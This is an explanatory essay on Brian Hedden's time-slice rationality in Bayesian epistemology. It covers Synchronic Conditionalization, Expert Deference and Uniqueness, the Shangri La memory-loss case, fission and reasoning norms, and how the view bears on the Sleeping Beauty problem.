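# Time-slice rationality on memory loss, fission and Sleeping Beauty

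## What does time-slice rationality say?

Time-slice rationality is a view in epistemology and decision theory about what makes a person's beliefs and choices rational. Its defenders assess you as you are at one moment, a "time-slice", and hold that your earlier and later selves bear on what you should believe now only in the ways that other people do. The philosopher Brian Hedden named the view in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) and extended it to preference and action in a book, *Reasons without Persons*. Sarah Moss is its other main defender. Hedden does not assume that people consist of temporal parts, only that we can ask what a person is like at a given time.

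Hedden begins with Fickle Frank, a physicist who keeps changing his mind about the right interpretation of quantum mechanics. Frank is fairly sure of the Everett multiple-universe hypothesis at breakfast, but he prefers the Copenhagen interpretation by mid-morning and the de Broglie-Bohm theory at lunch, and he has changed his mind again by afternoon tea. He gets no new evidence all day. Hedden compares him with a group of physicists at a conference in Frankfurt who defend at least a dozen rival interpretations. Frank looks irrational and the physicists do not. Hedden explains this by the evidence they have, rather than by a special duty to be consistent with your own past opinions. Frank is at fault because his time-slices have the same evidence and still disagree. The physicists may disagree because their evidence differs, but they too would have to agree if they all had the same evidence.

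### Conditionalization and Reflection

Hedden works within Bayesian epistemology, where belief comes in degrees. Your credence in a claim is your degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1, and at any one time your credences should obey the laws of probability. For change over time, Bayesians add conditionalization. If P₀ gives your credences before you learn E, and P₁ gives them afterwards, then for every hypothesis H:

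P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Suppose you give credence 0.3 to dark clouds at dawn followed by rain, 0.2 to dark clouds and no rain, 0.1 to rain without dark clouds, and 0.4 to neither. Your credence in rain is 0.4. At dawn you see dark clouds. You rule out the two possibilities without dark clouds and divide your credences in the other two by 0.5, so that they add up to 1 again. Your credence in rain rises to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If you learn nothing further, it should stay there. Frank therefore directly violates conditionalization, since his credences changed although he learned nothing.

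The other rule in Hedden's sights is Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It concerns the credences you expect to have later:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

In words, supposing that you will later have credence n in H, you should have credence n in H now. This is partly right. If an envelope on your desk holds your blood test results, and you know that reading them will make you optimistic about your health, you should be optimistic before you open it.

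### Two theses and the case for them

Hedden's view consists of two theses. According to Synchronicity, what you ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. Your past can still matter indirectly by shaping your present mental state, as it does through memory. According to Impartiality, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Conditionalization violates Synchronicity because it is a diachronic norm, one that governs how attitudes at different times fit together. Reflection is a synchronic norm, since it relates your present beliefs to your present expectations, but it violates Impartiality by singling out your future self for deference. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of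 norm with the diachronic "follow through on the plans you made yesterday" and the synchronic "follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday."

One argument for both theses comes from puzzles about personal identity. Philosophers disagree about whether you would survive teletransportation, or an accident that left two equally good duplicates in your place. Hedden claims that knowing what evidence each person in such a case has is enough to work out what each should believe. But conditionalization ties your credences to an earlier person's only if that person was you. Someone stepping out of the teletransporter would therefore have to settle whether they were the person who stepped in before responding to a weather report, which seems absurd. Facts about identity can still matter as evidence. If two people seem to have told you the same thing and you then learn that they were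 one person, you should give the testimony less weight. On Hedden's account, this is because the two reports had a common cause, and you should discount Bob's report in the same way if he is only repeating what Alice told him.

The other argument, from internalism, supports Synchronicity alone. Internalists think that being rational means believing sensibly given your perspective on the world, so the reliability of your eyesight matters only through its effect on your mind. Hedden takes your perspective to be your present mental state, and concludes that the reliability of your memory, and your past generally, should also matter only through their effect on that state. This mild form of internalism does not require special access to your own mental states, and even Timothy Williamson, who identifies your evidence with what you know, would count as an internalist in this sense because he takes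 knowing to be a mental state. Doody puts the idea in terms of guidance, since you have to decide at a particular time and may not have access to facts about your past by then. The argument depends heavily on equating your perspective with your present mental state, however, and a defender of diachronic norms need not accept that step. The identity argument does not rely on it, and is probably the stronger of the two.

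### The replacement rules

In place of conditionalization Hedden puts Synchronic Conditionalization. Let P be the uniquely rational prior probability function, which encodes how plausible each proposition is before any evidence comes in. If your total evidence at a time is E, then your credence in H at that time should be P(H | E). Nothing in the rule refers to what you believed earlier. It nevertheless agrees with ordinary conditionalization whenever your evidence only grows. Suppose your total evidence is E₁ at the earlier time and E₁ ∧ E₂ at the later one. Then:

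P₁(H) = P(H | E₁)

P₂(H) = P(H | E₁ ∧ E₂) = P₁(H | E₂)

The last expression is what you would get by conditionalizing your earlier credences on the new evidence. So the stability we expect of rational people is a by-product of their being rational at each moment. The two rules give different results when evidence is lost, as in ordinary forgetting or in Frank Arntzenius's story of a traveller to Shangri La who may have false memories of the road. Not everyone accepts that present evidence should settle such cases. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, uses examples of deteriorating evidence to argue that rational belief need not be proportioned to the evidence, because that demand clashes with compelling norms on how beliefs change.

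Reflection needs more repair. Suppose you expect to go out drinking tonight, and expect that once drunk you will overestimate your ability to drive home safely. Under Reflection you should share that confidence now, while sober. Or suppose you expect that in ten years you will have little idea what you ate this morning. Under Reflection you should be unsure about it now, with the cereal bowl in front of you. Several philosophers had patched the principle by adding exceptions for future irrationality and lost evidence. Hedden prefers a more general rule, Expert Deference. Someone is an expert relative to you if you believe that they have strictly more evidence than you and assess it rationally, and then:

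P_you(H | A is an expert with credence n in H) = n

You need not defer to your drunken self, who fails the rationality condition, or to your forgetful self, who fails the evidence condition. The rule therefore avoids the counterexamples without special exceptions. It also covers cases that the patched Reflection leaves out. For example, you should defer to a well-informed weather forecaster, and if in ten years you believe that you once believed you were eating cereal, you should defer to your past self about that breakfast.

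You could not defer to two experts who disagreed, but Hedden argues that you can never rationally be certain that two experts disagree. Suppose you know the credences of two experts, Alice and Bob. Each has all your evidence and more, so each also knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same priors and this sort of common knowledge must have the same credence. More generally, Expert Deference follows from the probability axioms provided that you are certain what the rational prior is, that you share it, and that the bodies of evidence the expert might have are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

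These are strong assumptions, and the one about evidence can fail. In an example of Williamson's, you give credence 1/3 to each of three worlds. In world 1 you will learn only that you are in world 1 or 3, in world 2 only that you are in world 2 or 3, and in world 3 that you are in world 3. Your later credence that you are in world 1 or 2 will therefore be 1/2 in either of those worlds and 0 in world 3. So if you suppose now that your later credence will be 1/2, you can be certain that you are in world 1 or 2, and it would be a mistake to defer to the 1/2. The patched Reflection fails in the same case. Hedden therefore claims only that if there is truth in the patched Reflection, it comes from Expert Deference.

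### Why Uniqueness matters

Both replacement rules and the verdict on Frank rely on a uniquely rational prior. Uniqueness is the claim that a body of total evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends the rival view, permissivism, which holds that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence. If permissivism is true of quantum mechanics, Frank might hold a rational opinion about it at breakfast and a different, equally rational one at lunch. A diachronic norm could forbid the switch, but Hedden has given up such norms, so he needs the evidence to rule out all but one of Frank's possible opinions.

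Hedden offers what he calls preliminary considerations for Uniqueness. Permissivists must admit that they could rationally have started from different priors, and so must regard their own beliefs as in some sense arbitrary. He also argues that the same evidence cannot support a proposition to two different degrees. He has two replies to the common objection that reasonable jurors disagree after the same trial: a juror can be reasonable in the everyday sense without being ideally rational, and jurors have different memories and background information, so their total evidence differs. Greco and Hedden (2016) later added an argument in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* based on how we use the word "rational". We use it to decide whose opinions to defer to and to plan what to believe in various situations, and they argue that permissivism conflicts with both uses.

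It is hard to say what could single out one prior. Rudolf Carnap tried to do it with formal rules and failed, and attempts to state a consistent principle of indifference have failed too. Hedden concedes that no finite list of formal principles can single out one prior. He appeals instead to substantive constraints, such as a preference for simpler and more explanatory hypotheses, and points out that moderate permissivists also need these if they want to exclude sceptics and people who reason counterinductively. Where simplicity and explanatory power conflict and there is no correct way to trade them off, he suggests keeping all the reasonable priors as a set and conditionalizing each of them on your evidence. Moss has also defended such imprecise credences from a time-slice standpoint.

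Permissivists have an answer to the charge that they cannot condemn arbitrary switching. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, distinguish the claim that each person has one rational response to given evidence from the claim that everyone has the same one. A person's evidential standards, which Bayesians model as a "hypothetical prior", determine what that person should conclude, but other people may rationally have different standards. According to Ye (2019), defenders of Uniqueness reply that this only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. Titelbaum and Kopec answer that your standards are the point of view from which you weigh evidence, and that a point of view neither has nor needs evidential support. Titelbaum also worries that the single correct relation of support required by Uniqueness would have to favour predicates like "green" over gerrymandered ones like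 "grue" (green if examined before some date, otherwise blue). He argues that you could not learn from experience which predicates to favour, because you would already need to know this to interpret the experience.

This reply protects permissivism, but it is of little help to a permissivist who also accepts Synchronicity. It implies that Frank is irrational only if he has to keep the same standards from breakfast to tea, and Titelbaum and Kopec acknowledge that Subjective Bayesians secure this by requiring consistency over time. If Frank's standards change along with his opinions, each of his time-slices is rational. Hedden does describe a fallback for time-slicers who reject Uniqueness. They can say that, at each moment, you ought not to be disposed to abandon your current credences for others without new evidence. This requirement is synchronic because it concerns only your present dispositions.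 But dispositions do not always manifest, and Hedden notes that someone with impeccable dispositions could still undergo a dramatic swing in belief.

Woodard's *A Puzzle About Fickleness* compares Fran, who reconsiders every day for a month how Amelia Earhart died and keeps changing her answer, with Tom, who changes his mind once. If the evidence supports suspending judgment, every time-slice of both is mistaken, so Uniqueness alone does not explain why Fran seems to be doing worse. Woodard's explanation is that each reversal gives Fran more evidence that she is unreliable on the question. Hedden could adopt this explanation, since a remembered track record is part of one's present evidence, but it would not apply to someone who forgot each change of mind. It also does not resolve another of Woodard's cases, in which Hedden's theory counts someone who leaps at random to the right credence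 as rational, but not a careful reasoner who ends up slightly off. Hedden responds that his theory concerns which beliefs your evidence supports, and that a good general disposition can excuse the careful reasoner.

### Is Synchronic Conditionalization a good substitute?

Lisa Cassell (2025), in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, grants the case against diachronic norms but argues that the available substitutes are inadequate. Hedden's rule has trouble with conflicting evidence. Suppose a bird looks blue to you, then a moment later looks some other colour, and you remember the first look. If appearances give you evidence and memory preserves it, your total evidence now includes both "the bird is blue" and "the bird is not blue", and you cannot conditionalize on a contradiction. Hedden cannot simply discard memories, because retaining evidence makes his rule agree with conditionalization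 in ordinary cases. He could count only truths as evidence, or only reports such as "it looked blue to me a moment ago". Cassell objects that he would then have to give up his claim that the rule is compatible with any theory of evidence.

That seems a fairly minor drawback. Hedden's paper also suggests an answer, through a case in which you see a red jellybean and then get evidence that you are colour-blind. The proposition that the jellybean is red is then no longer part of your evidence. But he does not say how to decide which of two conflicting propositions should be dropped.

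Christopher Meacham had proposed a different substitute in 2010, without endorsing the view that all norms are synchronic. His rule is to take each credence function you might have had before, conditionalize it on your new evidence, and average the results, weighting each by your present credence that the function was yours. This requires no unique prior. But people often have no opinion about their earlier credences, and then the rule gives them no answer. Cassell adds that you can be certain about what you used to believe and still be wrong, so Meacham's rule can differ from conditionalization even when you are certain. Cassell thinks that Hedden's rule is too similar to conditionalization, sharing even its trouble with inconsistent evidence, and that Meacham's is not similar enough.

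Cassell's own substitute keeps Hedden's prior and uses your beliefs about your own reliability to weigh conflicting evidence. Where the Eᵢ are the conflicting propositions and R(Eᵢ) is your present confidence that Eᵢ came from the most reliable process, your credence in A should be:

Σᵢ P(A | Eᵢ) × R(Eᵢ)

Suppose you are three times as confident in the process behind the first look at the bird as in the process behind the second. "Blue" then gets weight 0.75 and "not blue" gets 0.25. Suppose also that the rational prior gives a blue bird here a 0.8 probability of being a jay, and a bird of another colour a 0.2 probability. Your credence that the bird is a jay should then be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.65. If you have no view about reliability, you weight the propositions equally. When nothing conflicts, a single proposition gets weight 1 and the rule reduces to Hedden's. But P is still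 the uniquely rational prior, so a permissivist has as much reason to resist Cassell's rule as to resist Synchronic Conditionalization.

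## What should you believe after memory loss or duplication?

Hedden's rule and conditionalization give different results when you lose evidence and when nobody can say for certain which earlier person you were. The best-known case of lost evidence is Two Roads to Shangri La, which Arntzenius published in 2003. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If you go by the mountains, you keep your memories of the journey. If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memories of it with memories of a mountain journey as you enter Shangri La. You know all of this before you set out.

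Suppose the coin lands heads. Before the toss, your credence that you will go by the mountains is 1/2. Once you are in the mountains, it rises to 1 or nearly 1. Then you enter Shangri La. Nobody alters your memory, yet it seems that your credence should fall back to 1/2, because you would now seem to remember the mountains whichever way you had come, and only a coin toss decided your route.

Conditionalization does not permit this fall in credence. It lets you change your credences only when you learn something, and on arrival you learn nothing that bears on your route, since you knew all along that you would arrive with mountain memories. In any case, conditionalizing can never lower a credence of 1. But Hedden points out that the problem does not depend on extreme credences, since a traveller who was only 0.99 confident of the route while among the mountains would have to stay at 0.99.

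Synchronic Conditionalization goes back to the rational prior and applies it to the evidence you have on arrival. Let M be the proposition that you came by the mountains and A the proposition that you arrive with apparent memories of them. Given the story, A was certain to be true on either route, so:

P(M | A) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2

Now change the story so that the guardians tamper with a sea traveller's memory only with probability q, and otherwise leave it alone. Then:

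P(M | A) = (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q)

If q is 0.1, your credence on arrival should be about 0.91. It should be 1 if the guardians never tamper and 1/2 if they always do. Under conditionalization, a traveller who was certain while in the mountains stays certain whatever q is.

Arntzenius argued that Bayesians had overlooked one way rational credences can change. Two different courses of experience can lead to the same state of mind, and someone in that state cannot tell which one they went through. Their credence should then spread out again over both. This applies even to the mountain traveller, who has lost no memories, because it is enough that the other course could have led to the same state. Conditionalization can't produce this change because it only rules possibilities out and can't restore them. Arntzenius attributed some of his other puzzles instead to beliefs about one's own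 place in time.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, replied that the examples reveal no new limits on conditionalization or Reflection, because the mathematical theory of prediction already assumes that a person's information only accumulates. A post on the forum LessWrong, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, claims that Arntzenius's puzzles require only conditionalizing on evidence. The dispute with Hedden may be partly verbal. He agrees if "conditionalizing" means applying a fixed prior to everything you know now, but he objects to starting from yesterday's credences.

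### Does the traveller still know the route?

An obvious objection is that the mountain traveller remembers the mountains, while the sea traveller only seems to remember them. On Williamson's view of knowledge and evidence, the two travellers arrive in different mental states, and the mountain traveller's evidence includes the fact that this traveller came by the mountains. Even Hedden's rule would then give that fact credence 1.

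Hedden answers that you lose this knowledge as you enter. A belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning roughly that you could not easily have held it falsely. Your belief was safe in the mountains, because if the coin had landed tails you would have been looking at the ocean. It is no longer safe when you arrive, because if the coin had landed tails you would have the same belief and be wrong. Hedden adds that if you give up the belief in response to your situation, you certainly no longer have the knowledge. Even on Williamson's view, your evidence would then not support certainty, but conditionalization would still require it.

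Hedden admits that he cannot decisively establish the point about safety, and the variant with q shows where it is weakest. Suppose the guardians tamper with one sea traveller in a million. Many people would say that you then know how you came. A theory that counts knowledge as evidence would give you credence 1, whereas the calculation from apparent memory gives very slightly less. Synchronic Conditionalization does not settle which is right, because Hedden leaves open what evidence is. If this case fails, he says, his argument could use any other in which you lose knowledge without gaining evidence against what you knew. But he notes an argument by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that there are no such cases if knowledge is a matter of safety.

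In *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, Spohn (2017) had come across only one philosopher, Hawley, who doubted the answer 1/2. Hawley argues that you lose no information on entering Shangri La and so should remain certain. Spohn agrees that you lose none, but thinks Hawley neglects what you know about how you got your beliefs. Someone who had never heard of the guardians' trick, or had forgotten it, should trust their memories, even if they came by sea. The right answer is 1/2 because you know about the trick, and that knowledge is part of your present evidence.

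### Ordinary forgetting

Conditionalization conflicts with ordinary forgetting as well as with cases involving magic guardians. Hedden's breakfast example against Reflection shows this too. In ten years you will have forgotten the cereal you had for breakfast, probably without having learned anything new about it, yet conditionalization requires you to remain certain that you ate it. Hedden calls this "crazy", which seems right. Williamson had already traced the problem to the rule's assumption that once a proposition is part of your evidence, it stays there for ever.

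A defender could answer that conditionalization covers only what to do when you learn something, and gives no instructions about forgetting. Hedden replies that it would then be an incomplete account of rational belief change, and that we want a theory with the right answer about Shangri La rather than one with no answer. He also considers Jeffrey conditionalization, a generalization for cases in which experience changes your credences without making you certain of anything. Where the Eᵢ are exclusive possibilities that together cover every case, and experience shifts your credences in them directly:

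P₁(H) = Σᵢ P₀(H | Eᵢ) × P₁(Eᵢ)

With some technical adjustments, this formula can represent forgetting. But if each Eᵢ is a single possible world, it can represent any change of credence, including Frank's changes of mind. To rule out any changes, you have to say which ones count as learning, and forgetting does not seem to.

Michael Titelbaum offered a better extension in 2013. Compare your credences at two times. Let G be everything you are certain of only at the later time, and L everything you are certain of only at the earlier time. Titelbaum's rule is, in essence:

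P₁(H | G) = P₂(H | L)

If you have lost nothing, the rule is ordinary conditionalization. If you have gained nothing, being reminded of what you forgot should return your later credences to your earlier ones. The rule can also handle Shangri La if you compare the traveller's credences before departure and on arrival. The traveller is certain of the same things about the route at both times, so the credence on arrival should again be 1/2. In the variant with q, the traveller has gained A, and the rule gives 1/(1 + q).

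Spohn also arrives at 1/2, by appealing to the traveller's earlier belief. On his principle, if you regard your present state of belief as worse than an earlier one, you should adopt the earlier one so far as you know what it was. If you have forgotten when your dental appointment is, but learn that yesterday you believed it was on Tuesday, you should believe that it is on Tuesday. The traveller remembers starting out with a credence of 1/2 and so should return to it. Spohn extends this from the coin to any hypothesis, arguing that if you initially believed it to degree x, you should return to x on arrival. He concedes that his treatment is incomplete, because the traveller's position first improves and then gets worse, and his principles deal with only one change at a time.

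Shangri La therefore counts against conditionalization, but it does not show that every diachronic norm is mistaken. Hedden allows that Titelbaum's approach may give the right results and says only that his own is simpler and better motivated. Spohn holds that if the traveller also forgets the initial credence x, the credence on arrival "may be anything". The rational prior does not depend on what anyone remembers, so Hedden's rule still specifies a credence, but only if Uniqueness is true.

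### Biased and deliberate forgetting

The synchronic rule looks less attractive when the forgetting has a discreditable cause. Suppose a racial prejudice makes you want H to be true, so you selectively forget the evidence against H. The evidence you still remember supports H, so you believe it. Hedden accepts that, by his rule, your belief is rational. If you still have the prejudice, you are irrational for having it, but your belief in H may still be rational. If you have since lost the prejudice, you need not be irrational in any way.

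Hedden defends the verdict by varying how the evidence goes missing. The prejudice might have kept you away from the conferences and bookshops where you would have met the evidence against H. If you had no reason to suspect this, Hedden thinks your belief would be rational. Or the prejudice might have triggered a seizure that happened to destroy exactly your memories of that evidence, and few people would call the resulting belief irrational. He doubts that anyone can explain, without circularity, why it should be different when prejudice makes you forget in the usual way. Selective forgetting leaves you worse off epistemically, as does any other gap in your knowledge, but Hedden calls it unfortunate rather than irrational. His argument does not excuse ordinary motivated reasoning, in which people still have the unwelcome evidence but give it too little weight.

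The bookshop comparison is persuasive about the person's final belief but less persuasive about their conduct over the whole period, which is the kind of conduct Jennifer Carr's criticism of time-slice views concerns. Carr argues that if there are no diachronic norms, discarding evidence is permissible. Someone might read a report that undermines a favourite theory, then take a pill to forget the report. Their credences fit the evidence they have at each time, even though they have less of it after the pill. On a purely synchronic theory of belief, they are therefore not at fault at either time. Carr complains that such a theory even treats these people as epistemic ideals, although they seem plainly irrational.

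Hedden has a partial answer. Taking the pill is an act, so we can assess the decision by what the person believed and wanted at that moment. In his book he argues along these lines that good habits of evidence-gathering need no special norms, because their rationality follows from more general synchronic ones. But by those standards, someone who wants comfort more than truth might choose the pill sensibly, and Carr objects that there would still be something wrong with them as a believer.

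Carr concludes that some norms are fundamentally diachronic, and that we should give up at least the strong form of internalism that excludes them. In place of conditionalization, Carr suggests a rule that your credences should change because of your evidence and not because you merely changed your mind. This rule lies between conservatism, on which you should keep your opinions unless you have reason to change them, and evidentialism, on which your opinions should depend only on your evidence. It would imply that Frank is irrational without assuming Uniqueness, which is a considerable advantage for anyone who doubts that there is a single rational prior. But it also raises the question of whose earlier credences yours should be compared with, which Hedden's rule avoids.

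### Fission and psychological continuity

Hedden raises that question with a case of fission, in which one person has two equally good continuers. Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans and vaporizes her body, and at the same moment two exact duplicates appear, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has become Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

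Suppose Pre's credence in rain given dark clouds was 0.6, and Lefty now sees dark clouds. If Lefty is Pre, conditionalization requires her to have a credence of 0.6 in rain. If Lefty is someone else, it is as if she had just come into existence, and she may pick any permissible prior and apply it to her evidence. So whether she may have a credence of 0.8 depends on whether she is Pre, which Hedden thinks should make no difference. The machine will have left Lefty with Pre's credences, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to keep them.

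This argument is most damaging to permissivists. If there is only one rational prior, and Pre followed it, then Lefty should have a credence of 0.6 on either view of identity, provided that she has all of Pre's evidence.

The same difficulty arises if, before Pre enters the machine, someone tells her what Lefty and Righty will each believe about quantum mechanics. Under the patched version of Reflection, whether she should defer to either of them depends on whether she will be that person. Under Expert Deference, she needs to consider only whether they will be rational and better informed.

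On Hedden's view, Pre's history still matters to Lefty. Whether Lefty knows some fact or merely believes it may depend on how Pre learned it, and the meaning of Lefty's thoughts about water depends on Pre's past contact with water. But these are causal connections, and they hold whether or not Lefty is Pre.

That suggests a way to rescue diachronic norms. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is relation R, which is psychological continuity with the right sort of cause. Lefty and Righty are both R-related to Pre. Perhaps your credences should fit those of whichever earlier people you are R-related to. Meacham made a similar suggestion, with "epistemic continuity" in place of identity.

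Hedden first replies that psychological continuity comes in degrees. Presumably an earlier person's credences should constrain yours more tightly the closer the connection, but he does not see how to turn this into a formula, and a cut-off point would be arbitrary. His second reply is to ask why psychological continuity should matter at all. What you should believe depends on considerations that bear on the truth, and the fact that someone was psychologically continuous with you is not usually evidence about, say, the weather. The second reply seems much more serious, since solving the first problem might just take more ingenuity.

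### Norms for reasoning

Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) takes up the second reply. Podgorski accepts for the sake of argument that your mental state at a time settles which attitudes you should have at that time, but it does not follow that all of rationality is synchronic. Podgorski thinks Hedden makes a mistake similar to that of Zeno, who argued that an arrow in flight never moves because there is no instant at which it moves. You can disobey an order such as "Don't move!" only over an interval. Similarly, there may be rational requirements on things that take time, above all on reasoning. Internalists can accept such requirements, because your perspective during an interval consists of your mental states during that interval.

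Podgorski proposes that norms apply to causal processes in the mind. This would explain why they apply only to time-slices with the right psychological connections, since the processes consist of those connections. It would also make degrees of connection less of a problem, because a looser connection between two time-slices just means that fewer such processes run from one to the other. Conditionalization doesn't require any such process, so a person could satisfy it even if a series of lightning strikes happened to rearrange their credences in the right way.

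Podgorski supports the proposal with two kinds of case. In the first, your friend Minnie promises on the thirteenth of the month to come to your birthday party. She normally breaks her promises, but she is superstitious and always keeps those she makes on the thirteenth. You know all this. Forming a belief about whether she will come takes you a moment, and you forget the date at the instant you finish. Your evidence at that instant supports believing that she won't come. Podgorski claims it is still rational to form the belief that she will, because to reach the opposite belief you would have had to ignore excellent evidence while you still had it. In the second, the setup is the same, but you know in advance that you are about to forget. Podgorski thinks it would be bizarre to prepare for this by settling on a belief that you now have every reason to think false.

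The other case compares two worlds. In the first, A acquires some evidence and reasons from it to a new belief. In the second, B1 acquires the same evidence and begins the same reasoning, but lightning strikes her halfway through, and she forgets the evidence and stops. Elsewhere in that world, lightning puts B2's brain in the state it would have been in halfway through that reasoning, and she goes on to form the belief. The first half of B1's history and the second half of B2's together contain the same sequence of momentary states as A's. But A formed a belief in response to evidence, and nobody in the second world did. Podgorski infers that the rationality of A's reasoning depends on more than the rationality of A's time-slices.

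In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) found these cases unconvincing but conceded that the general challenge might give us reason to recognize norms on reasoning. He argued that these norms would derive from the more fundamental synchronic requirements, so a pattern of reasoning would be rational only insofar as it tends to help you satisfy those requirements. This fits the claim in his book that reasoning is a tool for thinkers of limited capacity, and that a theory of ideal rationality can do without norms for it.

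The reply deals fairly well with the first version of the Minnie case. Using all your evidence generally leads to beliefs that fit it, and this time you were unlucky. The second version is harder for Hedden, because you know that careful reasoning will leave you with a belief your evidence no longer supports, and it still seems to be the right way to reason. He could say that believing the truth is worth violating a synchronic requirement for an instant, but then the requirement no longer explains why the reasoning is good. The case does depend on forgetting at the exact moment the belief forms, so it would be rash to rest a whole theory on it. In *Emotions and Process Rationality*, Na'aman has since applied Podgorski's later argument about rational delay to emotions.

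Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness, even if true, can explain why Frank is irrational. The explanation requires Frank's evidence to stay the same while his opinions change. If your evidence depends on what you believe, wild enough changes in your beliefs change your evidence too. If your evidence is what you know, such changes can make you lose knowledge, and therefore evidence. And if your evidence is only your present experience, it is too limited to support much of what we believe about quantum mechanics or anything else. This problem may not arise in Frank's case, because he could keep all his knowledge of the experimental results while changing his mind about how to interpret them. But if he also kept losing and regaining his beliefs about the results, Hedden would need a theory of evidence on which those results remained part of Frank's evidence throughout.

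## Does the view answer one half or one third in Sleeping Beauty?

The traveller to Shangri La is unsure about the past but still knows what day it is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000, memory loss leaves Beauty unsure of the day too. She goes to sleep on Sunday knowing how the experiment will work. Experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday and then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes on Monday, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? How confident should she be if the experimenters then tell her that it is Monday?

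Philosophers have given three main answers:

| Position | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Elga, a thirder, pointed out that if the experiment ran many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. David Lewis replied that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and that waking tells her nothing relevant. Double halfing came later, and its defenders include Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham.

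### Priors over centres

Hedden's 2015 article does not discuss Sleeping Beauty, and his rule, Synchronic Conditionalization, does not settle whether the answer is one half or one third. Under this rule, your credences should come from conditionalizing the rational prior on your present evidence. Beauty's evidence bears partly on self-locating matters, such as whether today is Monday, so the prior has to cover centres (a person at a time in a possible world). The answer depends on how the prior divides probability among these centres.

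Suppose it gives 1/2 to each result of the toss and divides each half equally between Monday and Tuesday. There are then four centres with probability 1/4 each, and at one of them Beauty is asleep on Tuesday after heads. Waking rules that one out:

P(heads | awake) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

P(heads | awake and Monday) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2

Now suppose that only waking centres count. Heads has one, which gets the full 1/2, and tails has two, which get 1/4 each. Waking rules nothing out, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. Learning that it is Monday rules out one of the tails centres, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. So a thirder and a Lewisian halfer can follow the same rule and both start from a probability of 1/2 for heads. They need only disagree about whether Beauty might have occupied a sleeper's position.

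Double halfing requires further centres. Bostrom's *Sleeping Beauty and Self-Location* (2007) defends it as a hybrid of the two standard views. As the post *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* explains, Bostrom counts five centres: the three uninformed wakings, and two more for Beauty once she knows that it is Monday, one after heads and one after tails. A prior might give 1/4 to each of the informed centres, 1/4 to the uninformed waking after heads, and 1/8 to each of the two uninformed wakings after tails. Heads then has probability 1/2 among both the uninformed centres and the informed ones. This need not violate conditionalization, because when Beauty is told the day she loses the evidence that nobody has told her. But the prior looks contrived, because it gives Monday after tails twice as much weight when Beauty has been told the day as when she hasn't.

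If Uniqueness is true, at most one of these priors is rational, but Uniqueness does not settle which. *person moments make sense of anthropics* reaches a similar point by treating each momentary person as an agent who conditionalizes on whatever they can infer from their links to other momentary people. What they should believe then depends entirely on their priors and the possibilities they recognize. On this approach, memory loss is just an unusual link to an earlier agent, not an excuse for having no credences at all, which Arntzenius once suggested it might be.

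### The accuracy argument for double halfing

David Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, argues that time-slicers should be double halfers. One of Builes's arguments starts from the idea that credences should be as accurate as possible. The Brier score measures a credence's inaccuracy by the square of its distance from the truth, so a credence of h in heads scores (1 − h)² if the coin lands heads and h² if it lands tails. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton had shown that Beauty could try to minimize either of two quantities:

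Expected total inaccuracy = 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × (h² + h²)

Expected average inaccuracy = 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × (h² + h²)/2

The total is lowest when h is 1/3, and the average is lowest when h is 1/2. After Beauty learns that it is Monday, only one centre remains for each result of the coin toss, so both are lowest when h is 1/2. Beauty is therefore a thirder if she minimizes the total and a double halfer if she minimizes the average.

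Builes thinks that time-slicers cannot accept the goal of minimizing the total, because of a variant called Duplicating Beauty. Beauty wakes on Monday and then goes free. If a coin tossed that night lands tails, the experimenters create a perfect duplicate, who wakes on Tuesday in the same state of mind. A waking person has the same kind of uncertainty as before, but at most one waking in each possible world is their own. If you want to minimize your own total inaccuracy, your credence in heads should be 1/2 in this case and 1/3 in the original. According to Builes, the only relevant difference is whether the two wakings belong to one person, and under Impartiality that should not matter.

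Answering 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty but 1/2 in duplication cases also has odd results when identity is unclear. In Sorites Beauty, a surgeon replaces X% of Beauty's body with matching parts before the Tuesday waking. At 0% the case is Sleeping Beauty, and at 100% it is a case of duplication. If at 50% Beauty gives credence 1/2 to being the same person on both days, her credence in heads should presumably be a blend, 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 5/12, an answer that nobody has defended. If reading metaphysics journals then lowers her credence in the identity to 1/4, the blend becomes 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 11/24, so reading about personal identity changes her credence about a coin toss. (Builes's manuscript has 3/8, which swaps the weights.) She could avoid this by letting her credence depend on whether the two people really are identical, whatever she believes about it, but then she could not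 tell whether she was following the rule.

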